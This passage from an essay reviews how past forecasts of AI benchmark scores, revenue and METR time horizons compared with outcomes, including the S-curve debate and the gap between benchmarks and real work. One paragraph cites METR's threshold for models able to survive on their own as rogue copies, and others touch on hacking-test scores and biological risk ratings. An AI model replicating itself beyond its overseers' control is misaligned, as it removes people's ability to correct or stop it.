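| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | RE-Bench, January 2026: 0.73 | 1.13 | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | Around January 2025 | SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025: 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
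| AI Digest survey | Around January 2025 | Cybench, end of 2025: 62% | 82% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | Around January 2025 | RE-Bench, end of 2025: 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| AI Digest survey | Around January 2025 | OSWorld, end of 2025: 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey | Around January 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025: 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest survey | Around January 2025 | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
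| AI Digest survey | Around January 2025 | Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025: 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

(RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. The result of 1.13 covers five of its seven problems. OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics. The outcomes for Pimpale and colleagues are the scores at the end of 2025. Their SWE-Bench and Cybench forecasts in the table assume strong elicitation. With a simple set-up they forecast 54% and 55%.)

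The worst miss was on MATH. The Hypermind forecasters had expected a score of 52% in 2025, and Minerva reached roughly that level about three years early, in June 2022. The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark. But Steinhardt also paid around $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

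Forecasts improved the following year. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and the results were at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. But Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86%.

The XPT superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the results on MATH (9.3%), MMLU (7.2%) and QuALITY (20.1%), a reading test. These three results and the Olympiad medal weren't independent, because better language models raised all of the scores, so the four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The experts did better, giving the four outcomes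 an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they left out the new reasoning models. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach human level around December 2026, but this happened about a year earlier. Their 95% range for when a model would score 90% on Cybench began in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had solved every challenge.

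The AI Digest respondents' forecast for Cybench was wrong partly because many of them thought a company would hesitate to publish a high score on a hacking test. Their revenue forecast started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. If they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and expected it to triple, their forecast of $19.2 billion would still have been too low.

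Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risk to "high" during 2025, which it did. They doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help. This error matters more for safety than being off by a few points on SWE-Bench, and extrapolating a benchmark trend would not have corrected it.

### METR's time horizons

METR tried to get around the ceiling on percentage scores by measuring the length of task a model can complete, in the time a skilled human would need. It fits this formula to each model's results:

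p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon completes half of all two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to more than an hour and a half for o3. METR extended the trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029 and an 80% range from mid-2028 to mid-2030. If the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued, a model could reach that horizon as early as late 2026 or 2027. The range doesn't account for future changes in the trend, which METR considered the larger source of uncertainty.

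*tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, lists o3's April 2025 score as 1 hour 32 minutes. GPT-5, released that August, scored 2 hours 17 minutes. The increase corresponds to a doubling time of about six and a half months, close to METR's long-run rate. But o3 was already above the long-run trend line, so GPT-5 was too. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 2 hours 42 minutes, between the seven-month doubling trend and a newer four-month one.

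METR used that result for a safety forecast. The 97.5th percentile of its projections gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR judged that models below 20 hours would be very unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on their own as rogue copies. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 in April, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The forecast covered only OpenAI and assumed no sudden breakthrough, so these results don't refute it, but a government that had applied the same bound to the whole industry would have set it too low.

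### The forecast that growth would flatten

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth might already be slowing. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fit put the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at June 6, 2025.

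An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its inflection point. METR's record was 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025 and 1 hour 50 minutes in July, so the curve should level off between three and four hours. Opus 4.5 had already passed that level. METR published its score in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, and The Decoder reported it as 4 hours 49 minutes in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In its first update after the preprint, on February 20, METR added Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

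In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in a "hall of fame" of mistaken predictions that a trend was about to flatten, and official forecasts of solar power second.

Ge and colleagues had a second, more careful model, in which an AI system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by its reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve. This version stays close to METR's exponential trend until July 2026 and then flattens. Nobody has tested it with METR's data, because METR's public chart ends in May. The researchers stressed that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They later presented the argument at a conference under a less cautious title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

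The data can't show whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like exponential growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical analysis, found that four reasonable models fit the past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

A forecaster therefore needs some reason to expect a slowdown at a particular time. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Ord had made a similar argument about reinforcement learning a few months earlier.

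Alexander suggests a rule for people who don't understand what drives a trend, which is to expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the AI trend to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then

1 − 7/(7 + 2) ≈ 22%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the trend is the faster one that began around 2024, it is only two years old, and the same rule gives 1 − 2/(2 + 2) = 50%.

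### The error bars on recent scores

METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. On METR's newer set of tasks, GPT-5 scored about three hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5, so its score could imply very different rates of growth:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 7 months |
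| 12 hours | 3 months |
| 66 hours | 6 weeks |

The true uncertainty about growth is somewhat smaller, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise both models' scores. Even so, Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had really accelerated.

The range is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. Only 19 take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. The human times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

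On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

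It may be impossible to score either number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Cotra also doubts that the idea of a time horizon still makes sense for projects that take months, because a team can split most of them into shorter tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with extrapolating horizons. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult, so a model needed much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to o1 (40 minutes) may therefore have required little improvement. This can't explain the growth since then, and they don't dispute the exponential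 trend.

### Benchmark trends and real work

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a projection of 80% time horizons, which a commenter in tdko's thread read as reaching four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon was 27 minutes, about a ninth of that. But Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the projection was only a few months early.

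A more serious challenge is that these numbers may not hold outside the benchmark. In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared the benchmark trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark trend implies horizons of roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

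The benchmark side of this comparison is partly a forecast. The longest 80% horizon in METR's data is four hours, for Mythos Preview. Naam estimates the horizons of newer models using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using the four-hour figure instead shrinks the gaps to 15 and 27 times, though newer models are probably better than Mythos Preview.

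The two sides may also measure task time differently. METR's times come mostly from contractors who had never seen the task before. In METR's test on its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. If the companies count the time their own staff would need, this difference alone could reduce Naam's gaps to between about 2 and 8 times. However, METR's test was small, and familiarity helps more with fixing an existing program than with most tasks.

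The choice of an 80% success rate matters as well. Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and that β is 1, which gives an 80% horizon of four hours, as for Mythos Preview. Now suppose that a fixed share of real tasks fail however short they are, because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks. If that share is f, the chance of success becomes (1 − f) × h/(h + t):

| Tasks that fail at any length | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
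|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| 10% | 2 hours | 12.8 hours |
| 15% | 1 hour | 11.2 hours |
| 19% | 12 minutes | 9.9 hours |

A 19% failure rate is enough to lower the 80% horizon to about what Naam found, but it lowers the 50% horizon by less than half. But Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools, so the failure rate can explain the gap at OpenAI only if he didn't raise it enough.

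None of these replies explains his other finding, that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. In the formula above, doubling h doubles the 80% horizon, whatever the failure rate. Staff may have given better models harder tasks of the same length, which would slow the measured growth at OpenAI but not on a benchmark with fixed tasks. Four months is also a short period over which to measure a trend.

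Other evidence supports Naam's general point. METR itself wrote in 2025 that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR scores all its tasks automatically and that none involves working with anyone else. In 2026, METR tested six models on something closer to real research, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each model had up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already excellent entry. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain.

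Performance on real work therefore probably lags behind the benchmark trend, though by much less than 33 times if the time measurements differ as METR's test suggests. How much the lag matters depends on the use. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs a high success rate, but an attacker who can try repeatedly does not. A break-in also resembles a benchmark task in that it either works or doesn't.

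### Whether forecasters lean one way

Of the 12 forecasts of benchmark scores in the table, seven were too low, three were too high and two were close. The forecasts leaned modestly low, but this pattern is weaker than it looks because SWE-Bench and Cybench each appear twice. Nearly all the biggest errors were forecasts that were too low, partly because the best score on a benchmark can only rise. When the best MATH score was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but up to 87 points too low.

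Forecasters closer to the companies have erred in the same direction. METR's team didn't expect the faster progress it found at Anthropic, according to thezvi. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR estimated 1.9 times.

The results depend heavily on which questions are asked. People tend to write questions about new, difficult benchmarks that companies are competing on, where fast progress is most likely. Steinhardt also asked about robustness to images altered to fool a model, and progress there was slower than forecast. The AI Digest respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Outside AI, the XPT forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was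 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of AI progress. The overall record therefore supports a narrower claim, that since 2021 forecasters have tended to underestimate language models' performance on the tests where developers try hardest to improve it.

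Across all 38 resolved XPT questions, which included subjects other than AI, individual experts and superforecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The no-change algorithm did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, but it would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark.

AI Digest ran another survey for 2026, which nobody can fully score until the year ends. The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
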